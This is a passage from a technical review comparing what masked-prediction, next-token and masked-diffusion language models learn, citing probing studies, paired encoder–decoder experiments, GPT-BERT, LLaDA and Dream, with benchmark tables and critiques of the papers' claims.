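Training only on addition can also produce separate classes. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers this way from random weights. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three digits, and the probes identified parity and last digit with nearly perfect accuracy with both optimizers. When every number and sum was below 1,000 and fitted into one token, probe accuracy stayed near chance, and the spikes varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights.

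The suggested explanation is that adding long numbers in groups of three digits involves wrapping around at 1,000. For each group, the model has to compute

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

so 700 + 500 gives 200, with 1 to carry. Sums that fit in one token never wrap around, so nothing pushes the model towards remainders.

Another difference is that there are only about 500,000 short sums, and the model saw each one roughly 1,000 times. A closer comparison used six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Training with three digits per token produced both spikes and separate classes, but training with six produced neither. But six-digit tokens need a far larger vocabulary, so the model probably saw each token less often.

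The periods depend on the number base. Training on addition in base 10 separated numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and training in base 15 did the same for 3, 5 and 15. Training in base 16 produced no such separation. Fu and colleagues note that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are each the product of two numbers greater than 1 with no common factor, which lets a model split the problem into two smaller ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parity of the numbers added, in any base. Their wraparound argument also implies structure for every divisor of the wraparound point, which in base 16 would include 2.

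### Waves from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical reason why text should produce waves at all. They start from how often two words occur near each other:

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j within 16 words of each other, and Pᵢ is the overall probability of word i. M is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Models like word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate M.

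For the months of the year, the argument has three steps.

1. Suppose that M depends only on how far apart two months are, so that January and February have the same value as June and July.
2. Each row of the table is then a shifted copy of the row above. The main patterns of variation in any such table are sine and cosine waves.
3. The slowest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, so month t gets coordinates proportional to cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), and the twelve months lie on a circle.

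Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and in the layers of Gemma 2 2B when they gave it prompts such as "In the year 1776".

The months don't need to appear together for their embeddings to form a circle. When Karkada and colleagues set every value of M between two months to zero, embeddings with 1,000 entries still formed one. Other words provide the missing information. For example, "ski" is more common near "December" than near "August".

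Karkada and colleagues conclude that "task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles" largely govern this geometry. The word embeddings are learned from words on both sides, whereas Gemma 2 predicts from left to right, so finding the circle in both is some evidence that it doesn't require a particular objective. But the study doesn't compare matched masked and next-token Transformers, and it tests months, years and US states, mentioning number lines only as an example. Gemma 2's tokenizer, which splits years into single digits, also affected the vectors. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had unusually similar ones.

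For whole numbers, the theory fits the long waves better than the spikes. If two numbers occur together less and less often as the distance between them grows, the strength of each wave should fall steadily with its frequency:

aₖ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where k increases with frequency and σ sets how quickly the association fades. This gives no reason for a spike at period 10. Round numbers break the assumption that no position on the line is special, and their frequency in text accounts for the spike more directly. The compressed number lines of earlier experiments would also need a change to the theory, for example an association that depends on the ratio of two numbers and not on their difference.

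### Masked prediction with a different notation

The closest experiment on masked models is older and was designed to answer a different question. In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) trained NumBERT, a version of BERT, on Wikipedia and books with the usual masked prediction. They changed only the format of numbers in the text, using a form of scientific notation that shows each number's order of magnitude directly. For example, 314.1 became the digits 3141, an exponent marker, and the exponent 2.

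They then trained linear probes to predict the typical length, mass or price of an object from sentences such as "The dog is heavy". The probes predicted a probability distribution over 12 ranges, each covering a factor of ten. Accuracy is how often the most likely range was correct. Earth mover's distance measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one, so lower is better, and near misses increase it less than distant ones. The table includes ELMo for comparison, which learns by predicting the next and previous words.

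| Model | Accuracy: length | Mass | Price | Distance: length | Mass | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| NumBERT | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| ELMo | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.051 |

NumBERT's distance is 6% to 8% lower than BERT's for all three properties, but its accuracy is also slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues consider distance the more robust measure. When they applied the probes to a separate set of human judgments about which of two things is bigger or heavier, NumBERT got 76% correct and BERT got 71%. On standard language tests, NumBERT scored about the same as a BERT they had trained with identical settings.

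Changing the notation can therefore modestly change what a masked model learns about size, even when the objective stays the same. ELMo is weaker than BERT on most language tasks but did slightly better here. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ELMo reading words character by character, which gives it access to a number's digits. ELMo also differs from BERT in objective, architecture and training text, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

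These probes test sentences about objects, not the embeddings of numbers. They show that information about size passes from numbers to nouns during masked training, but they don't show whether masked training separates odd from even numbers or groups numbers by last digit. An easy first test would be to apply Fu and colleagues' probes to BERT, using only numbers that have their own tokens.

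## Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

Fu and colleagues varied the text, the architecture and the optimizer, but trained all their sequence models on next-token prediction. Two studies from 2025 keep the text and the architecture fixed and vary the objective at several model sizes, so their results can show how the effect of the objective compares with that of model size. They mostly measure benchmark performance, which is only indirect evidence about a model's vectors.

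### The same recipe at six sizes

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained six pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has an encoder trained by masked prediction and a decoder trained by next-token prediction. The two have the same training text, number of layers, vector length and learning rate, and differ only in the loss and the direction of attention. The training text contained 2 trillion tokens from web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources. The largest pair was trained on only a third of that because the team ran short of computing time.

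The encoders and decoders in this comparison are both competitive with existing models. The 150-million-parameter encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE, against 88.4 for ModernBERT. The 1-billion-parameter decoder averaged 59.0 on ten generative tasks, against 56.6 for Llama 3.2 1B.

In the table, the MNLI score is accuracy after further training. The retrieval score, from 0 to 100, measures how well a model ranks passages that answer a search query. The generative score is the average over the ten tasks, which include completing passages and answering trivia questions, and is measured without further training.

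| Parameters | MNLI: encoder | MNLI: decoder | Retrieval: encoder | Retrieval: decoder | Generative: encoder | Generative: decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
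| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

In every pair of equal size, the encoder scores higher on MNLI and retrieval, while the decoder has the higher generative average. The encoder leads by 1.9 to 3.6 points on MNLI. The decoder's lead on the generative tasks grows from 1.3 points in the smallest pair to 8.3 in the largest.

Over the whole range, size matters more than the training objective. Going from 17 million to 400 million parameters raises the encoder's MNLI score by 11.8 points, more than three times the largest gap between an encoder and a decoder of the same size. But each step up in size adds less than the one before. From 68 million parameters upwards, the encoder beats the next larger decoder on MNLI. For example, the 150-million-parameter encoder scores 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter decoder 88.2. Below 68 million, the larger decoder scores higher. On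 the generative tasks, the encoder beats the next smaller decoder in every case except one, in which the 1-billion-parameter encoder scores 50.7 and the 400-million-parameter decoder 53.1.

Weller and colleagues use that case as a main example, along with the 400-million-parameter encoder's win over the 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI. Both examples involve the 1-billion-parameter pair, which saw less text. If computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, that pair was trained with slightly less computation than the 400-million-parameter pair, so the examples don't cleanly test the training objective against scale. The paper also mentions wins over models ten times larger, but the largest size ratio in the table is about 2.7.

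The generative results varied by task. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the encoders did better than the decoders at every size except the largest. On TriviaQA, the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 18.3 and the encoder 6.4. To make an encoder generate text, the team put three mask symbols at the end of the input, had the model fill in the first, and repeated the process. Inputs like that are rare in masked training, so the procedure may account for part of the decoders' lead.

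### A larger gap with shorter fine-tuning

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, ran a similar comparison with less text and more variations. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters, normally on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages in the same order. They then trained each model further on 12 datasets, with five random seeds and six learning rates. The table averages three datasets per task, and its masked models are the ones trained with 40% of tokens hidden.

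| Task | 210M masked | 210M next-token | 610M masked | 610M next-token | 1B masked | 1B next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Tagging names | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Answering questions | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

In this comparison, the smallest masked model beats a next-token model nearly five times its size on classification and question answering. The objective makes almost no difference to tagging names. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising a name depends less on context from both sides than the other tasks do.

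Nearly two thirds of the gap in question answering at 610 million parameters comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, where the masked model scored 39.9 and the next-token model scored 0.4. Its questions are sentences with a blank to fill, so answering them is close to what masked models do in training. On SQuAD, the gap was 8 points.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers test it. At 1 billion parameters, masked prediction led on MNLI by 12.5 points in the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues but by only 1.9 in the study by Weller and colleagues. One likely reason is the length of fine-tuning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples and gave every model bidirectional attention for this stage, so a next-token model had at most 32,000 examples from which to learn to use right-hand context. Weller and colleagues allowed up to four passes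 through the MNLI training set. They had also pretrained their models on far more text.

Fine-tuning all the models with bidirectional attention partly separates the effect of the loss from that of attention direction, since every model can use right-hand context during the task. But the loss and attention direction still changed together in pretraining. A next-token model might do badly because of its pretraining loss, or because it couldn't attend to later words during pretraining. To separate these explanations, researchers would also need to pretrain a masked model with causal attention.

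Results from single training runs are somewhat noisy. The 1-billion-parameter masked models scored 68.4, 62.0, 70.3 and 69.6 on question answering at masking rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. There is no obvious reason for the 30% model to do so much worse than the 20% and 40% models, so the dip is probably random variation between runs. Such variation could explain a gap of one or two points between objectives, but not a gap of 26 points.

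### Switching from one objective to the other

Next-token models learn faster at first. After 5,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter next-token model scored 65.2 on retrieval and the masked one scored 54.5. By 20,000 steps, the masked model was slightly ahead. A next-token model gets a training signal from every token, which may be why it gains more from the same amount of text early on.

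Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore tried next-token training followed by masked training, keeping the total at 42,000 steps.

| Next-token steps, then masked steps | Classifying sentences | Tagging names | Answering questions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 42,000 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 10,000, then 32,000 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 21,000, then 21,000 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
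| 32,000, then 10,000 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 42,000, then 0 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Using next-token prediction for the first quarter of training gave the best result on every task, though the margin on retrieval is tiny. The model in the fourth row, which used masked prediction only for the last quarter of training, nearly matched the one trained only on masked prediction. A model can therefore gain most of what masked training adds on these benchmarks in a short phase at the end.

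In another experiment, they took models already trained on masked-word or next-token prediction and trained each for another 22,000 steps on masked-word prediction, about 52 billion tokens. The model first trained on next-token prediction scored slightly higher on classification (88.4 against 87.5), tagging and retrieval, and slightly lower on question answering. They concluded that adapting an existing decoder is currently the best way to get a strong encoder.

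Weller and colleagues concluded the opposite. They trained their finished models for another 50 billion tokens on the other objective, and the results for the 400-million-parameter models were as follows.

| Training | MNLI | Retrieval | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Next-token only | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Next-token, then masked | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Masked, then next-token | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

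Further training on masked-word prediction did not improve the decoder's MNLI score, but it closed about two thirds of its retrieval gap with the encoder. After further next-token training, the encoder lost its lead on retrieval but kept part of its lead on MNLI. The pattern was similar at all six model sizes, so retrieval depends mainly on the most recent objective, while MNLI scores still reflect the first objective.

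An encoder switched to next-token prediction can score much lower than a decoder. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the 1-billion-parameter decoder scored 32.0 and the switched encoder scored 18.9. But on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the switched encoder scored 37.0 and the decoder scored 27.0.

Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of text. They argue that the early advantage of next-token training remains after 100 billion tokens but is gone after 2 trillion. That is plausible, but the second stages differed too. Both lasted about 50 billion tokens, but one masked 40% of them and the other 15%, so the first model made nearly three times as many masked predictions. The second stage was also a third of all training in one study and about 2% in the other. Fine-tuning could also matter, because a decoder that scores 75.5 on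 MNLI after brief fine-tuning has more room to improve than one that already scores 88.2.

### Training on both objectives at once

*GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) combines the two objectives in one model, GPT-BERT, by changing the position from which it predicts a masked token. If "12" is hidden in "The box holds 12 eggs", BERT predicts it from the output vector at the hidden position. GPT-BERT predicts it from the output vector at "holds", one position earlier, as GPT-2 does, but with bidirectional attention that vector can also include information from "eggs". Both objectives can therefore use the same weights, with only the input and the attention pattern changing between them.

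A model like this would be useful for studying representations because training in both modes uses the top vector above "12" to predict the next token. In Voita and colleagues' comparison, the two models' top layers predict different tokens, which explains much of the contrast they found. Comparing the two modes of one model would avoid this confound.

Charpentier and Samuel trained GPT-BERT for the BabyLM Challenge, which limits training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. They varied the proportions of masked-word and next-token prediction in training, then tested each model with both bidirectional and causal attention. The best models had done at least seven eighths of their training on masked prediction when tested with bidirectional attention, and half or three quarters when tested with causal attention. Masked examples therefore helped even when the model worked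 from left to right.

They also fine-tuned each model on MNLI with both kinds of attention. Bidirectional attention raised the score of the model trained only on next-token prediction by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The gain was 1.2 points when 6.25% of training used masked-word prediction, and it grew to over 3 points with larger shares. Access to later words in fine-tuning seems to help little unless the model has already trained with it. This supports the idea that attention direction in pretraining explains part of the gaps that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found.

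The choice of text mattered at least as much as some of these changes. In the 10-million-word track, training only on Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and stories, lowered accuracy on BLiMP by 7.1 points compared with training on a mixture of three sources. BLiMP tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. Training on either of the other two sources alone lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

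Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, extended the method to 50 models with 470 million parameters. For the masked part they used masked diffusion, in which the share of hidden tokens varies from none to all. The combined loss is

L = α · L(next-token) + (1 − α) · L(masked)

so α = 1 is pure next-token training. Every model trained on 32 billion tokens in total, but some saw 32 billion different tokens and others saw a smaller set up to 128 times. The table compares pure next-token training with the best mix, testing both from left to right. The scores average nine tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result.

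| Times the model saw each text | Next-token only | Best mix | α in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 63/64 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 3/4 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 1/8 |

When the training text is repeated many times, the next-token model overfits: it keeps improving on that text but gets worse on new text. Masked training protects against this, presumably because it hides different tokens each time, which makes the repeats less alike. Without repetition, the mix is only 0.8 points ahead and does worse on four of the nine tasks. Some of that lead could come from choosing the best of several mixes.

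These results help explain why GPT-BERT did best with mostly masked training. It processed about 31 billion tokens from a corpus of 100 million words, so it must have trained on each text roughly 200 times. The best balance of objectives depends on how much text is available, so it is hard to rank the objectives without specifying the data.

Samuel and Charpentier also tested their models with bidirectional attention. With little or no repetition of the training data, models that gave masked prediction between 0.4% and 6% of the weight clearly beat models trained only on masked prediction. A model can apparently learn most of what it needs to fill in gaps from next-token training. If the two objectives taught very different things about language, such a small share of masked training probably wouldn't be enough. This is an inference from scores, as the paper doesn't compare the models' vectors.

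Samuel and Charpentier also describe an experiment by Xue and colleagues that comes closer to separating the effect of the loss from the effect of attention direction. Xue and colleagues gave masked diffusion models causal attention, as in ordinary next-token models, and concluded that masked diffusion alone is a suboptimal objective for language.

### From scores to representations

Besides running benchmarks, Weller and colleagues did a case study on gender bias, in which each model chose a pronoun in sentences about people's occupations, split evenly between male and female stereotypes. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than decoders of the same size, and both favoured male pronouns over female ones. The encoders filled in a masked pronoun, while the decoders scored whole sentences, so the method may have contributed to the difference. The results only show which pronouns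 the models chose, so their vectors could still represent gender in similar ways.

The paired models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues released would allow more direct tests. They use Llama 3's tokenizer, which has separate tokens for whole numbers, so researchers could apply Fu and colleagues' parity and last-digit probes to masked and next-token models trained on the same text. They would need to train only the probes.

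### Training targets with little linguistic content

The main counterexample to a strong effect of the objective on representations comes from Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*. They trained the BERT-base architecture from scratch on books and Wikipedia with five different targets:

- the hidden token itself, as in BERT
- whether a token has been replaced, either by another from the same text or by a random one
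- the first character of the hidden token
- the sum of the hidden token's character codes, divided by 5, keeping only the remainder
- a random label from 0 to 4 for each hidden token

The fourth target seems unrelated to language. The character codes for "eggs" are 101, 103, 103 and 115, which add up to 422 and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. For "12", the sum is 99 and the remainder is 4.

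Alajrami and Aletras then trained small neural networks as probes for nine properties of sentences, such as tense, length and the depth of the grammatical tree. The table gives the average accuracy across all nine, using the best layer for each property, and two of the individual results. For "swapped words", the probe has to detect whether two neighbouring words have changed places, and for "odd word", whether a noun or verb has been replaced by another. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on both.

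| Training target | Average of nine probes | Swapped words | Odd word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden token | 76.4 | 86.5 | 61.7 |
| Replaced or not | 78.1 | 91.3 | 59.6 |
| First character | 76.4 | 85.0 | 56.5 |
| Character-code remainder | 76.1 | 82.7 | 54.0 |
| Random label | 67.3 | 68.9 | 50.4 |

On average, predicting a remainder gave almost the same probe accuracy as predicting the word. (For identifying the top-level parts of a sentence, the paper's text reports 83.6% for masked prediction, but its table lists that figure for the second target and 76.9% for masked prediction.) Alajrami and Aletras suggest that training data and model size matter more than the objective. But they didn't vary the data, and size also had little effect on the probes. Cutting the masked model from 12 layers to 4 and shortening its vectors lowered average accuracy by only about 3 points.

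The strange targets also require much the same knowledge of context as masked prediction. Every token has a fixed remainder, so the best way to predict the remainder is to work out which words fit the gap and add up the probabilities of those that share a remainder. The model gets less feedback than in masked prediction, because five classes carry at most 2.3 bits of information per prediction. The first-character target works the same way. The experiment shows that masked prediction can lose much of the detail in its target with little effect on the results of these probes.

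Where the results differ between objectives, the differences fit the training tasks. The model trained to detect shuffled tokens was best at detecting swapped words. The model trained to predict whole tokens was best at identifying an odd word, scoring 11.7 points above chance compared with 4.0 for the remainder model. This task depends on exactly which words fit, a detail the coarser targets leave out.

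The results with random labels raise doubts about the probes. These labels contain no information about language, yet the 4-layer model trained on them averaged 71.9, close to the masked model's 73.3. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from the architecture, the input tokens and the probe. Belinkov's review reported the same problem with random networks. The probes also use only the vector of BERT's start symbol, so they provide little evidence about the vectors of individual words or numbers.

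The targets differed more clearly in benchmark scores. After fine-tuning, the five 12-layer models averaged 79.8, 79.8, 76.7, 75.2 and 56.4 on GLUE, in the order of the table. Training the model to predict a remainder instead of the hidden token lowered the average by 4.6 points, about as much as cutting the masked model to 4 layers, which lowered it by 5.1.

The study doesn't test the contrast between BERT and GPT-2, because none of its five targets is next-token prediction and all five models had bidirectional attention. Later work on that contrast has found differences in benchmark scores, as in the paired models, and in the symmetry of attention weights, as Saponati and colleagues showed with matched models. Probes have found less difference. Li and Subramani's probes, for example, recovered inflection well from both BERT and GPT-2. So the finding that simple grammatical properties are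 easy to decode under many objectives still looks sound, but it doesn't extend to how vectors are arranged or how a model uses them.

### Which parts of a vector affect predictions

*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) studies use more directly. The four "objectives" it compares are criteria for deciding which parts of a vector to keep, not training objectives. It covers four next-token models (three sizes of Pythia, and OLMo-1B) and three masked models (two sizes of EuroBERT, and ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder).

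They took vectors from six layers of each model at eight points in its training, split them into components, and gave each component a weight between 0 and 1. They chose the weights to meet one of the criteria while keeping as little as possible, then put the reduced vectors back into the model and measured how its predictions changed. The components need not correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

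Across the seven models, the method kept a median of 73.0% of the total weight to reproduce the original vectors, but only 6.6% to preserve the model's predictions. With that 6.6%, accuracy fell by a median of 0.8 percentage points, even though the reduced vectors missed a median of about 96% of the variation in the originals. Preserving predictions took less weight than reproducing vectors in all seven models, so the pattern holds for both training objectives.

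This result is a reason for caution about most of the geometric evidence on words and numbers. Cosines, principal components and Procrustes alignment all depend on the directions in which vectors vary most, and much of that variation seems to have little effect on what the model predicts. These measures may therefore not show whether two models rely on similar information. The study used only one penalty strength for extra components and examined one prediction per text, so the exact percentages could change with a different set-up.

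Models with the same training objective did not always show the same trend over training. In the Pythia models, removing components generally changed predictions more later in training, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 for the three criteria that are calculated separately at each point in training. The smaller EuroBERT, trained by masked prediction, showed the opposite trend, with correlations of −0.79 to −0.62. But ModernCamemBERT, also trained by masked prediction, showed the same upward trend as Pythia. Bernas and colleagues treat such contrasts as descriptive only, because the models also differ in training text, tokenizer and architecture.

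## Masked diffusion and next-token models with billions of parameters

The encoders in the paired experiments have at most a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models. Masked diffusion language models, which generate text and are trained to fill in masked tokens at many masking rates, extend BERT's task to 8 billion parameters and beyond. Researchers can use them to compare the two kinds of objective in models as large as Llama 3 8B, although the models being compared also differ in many other ways.

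### From one masking rate to all of them

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. BERT's training procedure always selects 15% of the tokens. LLaDA's draws a new masking rate t for each text, anywhere between 0 and 1, and masks each token with probability t. The loss is

L(diffusion) = −E[ (1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̂) ], summed over the masked positions i

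where x̂ is the masked text and E is the average over texts, rates and random choices of mask.

In "The box holds 12 eggs", a masking rate of t = 0.2 hides one of the five tokens on average, and the loss on each hidden token is multiplied by 1/t = 5. A rate of 0.8 hides four on average, and the loss on each is multiplied by 1.25. The expected total weight is therefore five at every rate. Without the factor 1/t, heavily masked texts would dominate the loss.

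The weighting also relates the diffusion loss to next-token prediction. Suppose we reveal the five words in a random order, perhaps "eggs", "box", "12", "holds", "The", and add up −log p for each word given the words already visible. The diffusion loss is the average of this total over all 120 orders. GPT-2's loss is the total for the left-to-right order alone. BERT trains mostly on the late steps, when nearly all the text is visible.

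As a result, the diffusion loss is an upper bound on −log p for the whole text, the quantity that next-token training minimises. It also lets the model generate text. LLaDA starts from a row of mask symbols, predicts all of them, keeps some, masks the rest again and repeats.

Researchers can therefore test LLaDA on the same benchmarks as next-token models. It scored 65.9 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 65.4 for Llama 3 8B, and 49.8 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 57.6. When two models have similar ability, a difference between their vectors is less likely to arise only because one model is much weaker. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters.

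LLaDA's loss covers only masked positions, whereas BERT's 80/10/10 rule means that training sometimes scores the vector above a visible token. In LLaDA, the top-layer vector above a visible "12" is never scored and no later layer uses it, so training shapes it only through the weights it shares with other positions.

### How much each layer changes a vector

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared three models in March 2026:

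- LLaDA-8B, trained by masked diffusion from the start
- Qwen2.5-7B, trained by next-token prediction
- Dream-7B, which began as Qwen2.5-7B and then trained by masked diffusion

For each token, they took the cosine between its vectors in consecutive layers, cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁). A value near 1 means the layer barely changed the vector's direction. In LLaDA, the cosines stayed above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13, then became more varied, and were lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen and Dream had no such plateau. Their cosines dropped in places from layers 2 to 6 onwards, and the two models' curves followed each other closely.

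A cosine of 0.95 still allows a layer to change a vector a fair amount, by adding a perpendicular component a third as long as the vector itself. If twelve layers in a row did this, each in a new direction, the cosine between the first vector and the last would be only 0.54.

Goel and colleagues also compared the vectors of neighbouring tokens within a layer. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 in LLaDA's first 16 layers, but in Qwen and Dream the vectors differed substantially at every depth. They conclude that LLaDA forms "global" representations, which combine information from the whole text, and that Qwen and Dream are biased towards recent tokens.

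The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Earlier work on BERT and GPT-2 found that neighbouring vectors can be similar because they share a large component unrelated to the text. In a diffusion model, many neighbouring positions also hold the same mask symbol during generation. But the mask symbols can't be the whole explanation, because Dream generates from them too and its neighbouring vectors are less alike. Testing for recency bias would require changing an earlier or a later word and measuring how much the vector changes.

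### Removing layers

If LLaDA's early layers do little, the model should still work without some of them. Goel and colleagues skipped the layers with the highest cosines, never two in a row, and passed each vector unchanged to the next layer. They then tested the models on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the four tests.

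| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B Instruct | Dream-7B base | Dream-7B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

(The paper's introduction gives Qwen about 63% with two layers missing, which doesn't match its own table.)

LLaDA has 32 layers and the other models have 28, but this hardly affects the comparison. LLaDA kept 92% of its score without six layers (19% of its depth), while Qwen kept 43% without four (14%). Small differences mean little, since LLaDA's score on MATH-500 rose by 8% with two layers missing, but noise can't explain a gap this large.

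The skipping test is better evidence than the cosines because it intervenes on the model and measures the effect on its answers. It shows that LLaDA depends less on the skipped layers than Qwen does. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion objective, but LLaDA was also trained on about an eighth as much text (2.3 trillion tokens, compared with Qwen's 18 trillion), which might have led it to make less use of its depth. LLaDA is the only large model in the study trained by diffusion from the start, so the result could be specific to it.

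### Does the first objective leave a lasting mark?

Dream seems well suited to testing whether the effects of early next-token training persist. Its cosines resemble Qwen's, which Goel and colleagues take as evidence that initialization has a lasting effect. They also suggest that diffusion training partly reorganized the network, because when four or six layers were removed, Dream's base model kept more of its score than Qwen did. But the Qwen model in that comparison was instruction-trained. Dream's instruction-trained version did no better than Qwen, and did worse with four layers removed.

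Dream likely resembles Qwen in some ways because of how it was trained. According to Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, Dream has the same configuration as Qwen2.5-7B and started from its weights. The diffusion stage used 580 billion tokens, so about 97% of the final model's training text was used for next-token prediction.

Dream also kept Qwen's way of making predictions. Like GPT-BERT, it predicts each masked token from the vector one position earlier, whereas LLaDA uses the vector at the masked position. Ye and colleagues chose this to preserve what the network had already learned. When the word after a visible token is masked, training still scores the visible token's top vector as a prediction of the next word, so Dream never fully switched to BERT's kind of prediction.

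Dream's weights also seem to have stayed partly compatible with Qwen's. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, a 2026 paper, added the changes that instruction training had made to Dream's weights to Qwen's base model. Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 40.5 to 46.7, though its GSM8K score fell from 62.5 to 56.0. We would expect little benefit if diffusion training had moved Dream's weights very far from Qwen's.

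Yet Dream's abilities changed considerably. Ye and colleagues report that its base model scored 81.0 on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 21.0 for Qwen's and 46.0 for LLaDA's. So models with similar layer-to-layer cosines can differ greatly in what they can do.

The evidence supports a lasting effect of the first objective in these models, where the second stage was short and designed to preserve what the model had learned in the first. It doesn't show that the effect would survive a longer second stage, or one that predicted each token at its own position. In the smaller paired models, retrieval results followed the most recent objective, while MNLI results still reflected the first. Measuring Dream at several points during its diffusion training would show whether its resemblance to Qwen was fading.

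### Relations between nouns

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, looked at word meaning directly. Their July 2026 study compared ModernBERT-large, a masked model with 395 million parameters, with LLaDA-8B and the next-token model Llama 3.1 8B. They added fastText's static embeddings as a baseline. The study covers six relations between nouns:

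- hypernymy, from a specific term to a general one ("robin" to "bird"), and hyponymy, the reverse
- meronymy, from a whole to a part ("body" to "leg"), and holonymy, the reverse
- synonymy, or sameness of meaning
- antonymy, or oppositeness ("day" and "night")

The nouns came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word. The two nouns in a pair always came from different sentences, and no word form of a noun used to train the probe appeared in its test set. For nouns with final-layer vectors u and v, the probe gives each relation r the score

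z(r) = uᵀ W(r) v

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each relation has its own learned matrix W(r), which works much like the combined query–key matrix in attention.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. Cao and colleagues subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, so 0 means the probe did no better than that control.

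| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonymy | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronymy | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

All three language models separate unrelated pairs best, do moderately well on the four directional relations, and do worse on synonymy and antonymy. None of them beats fastText on antonymy.

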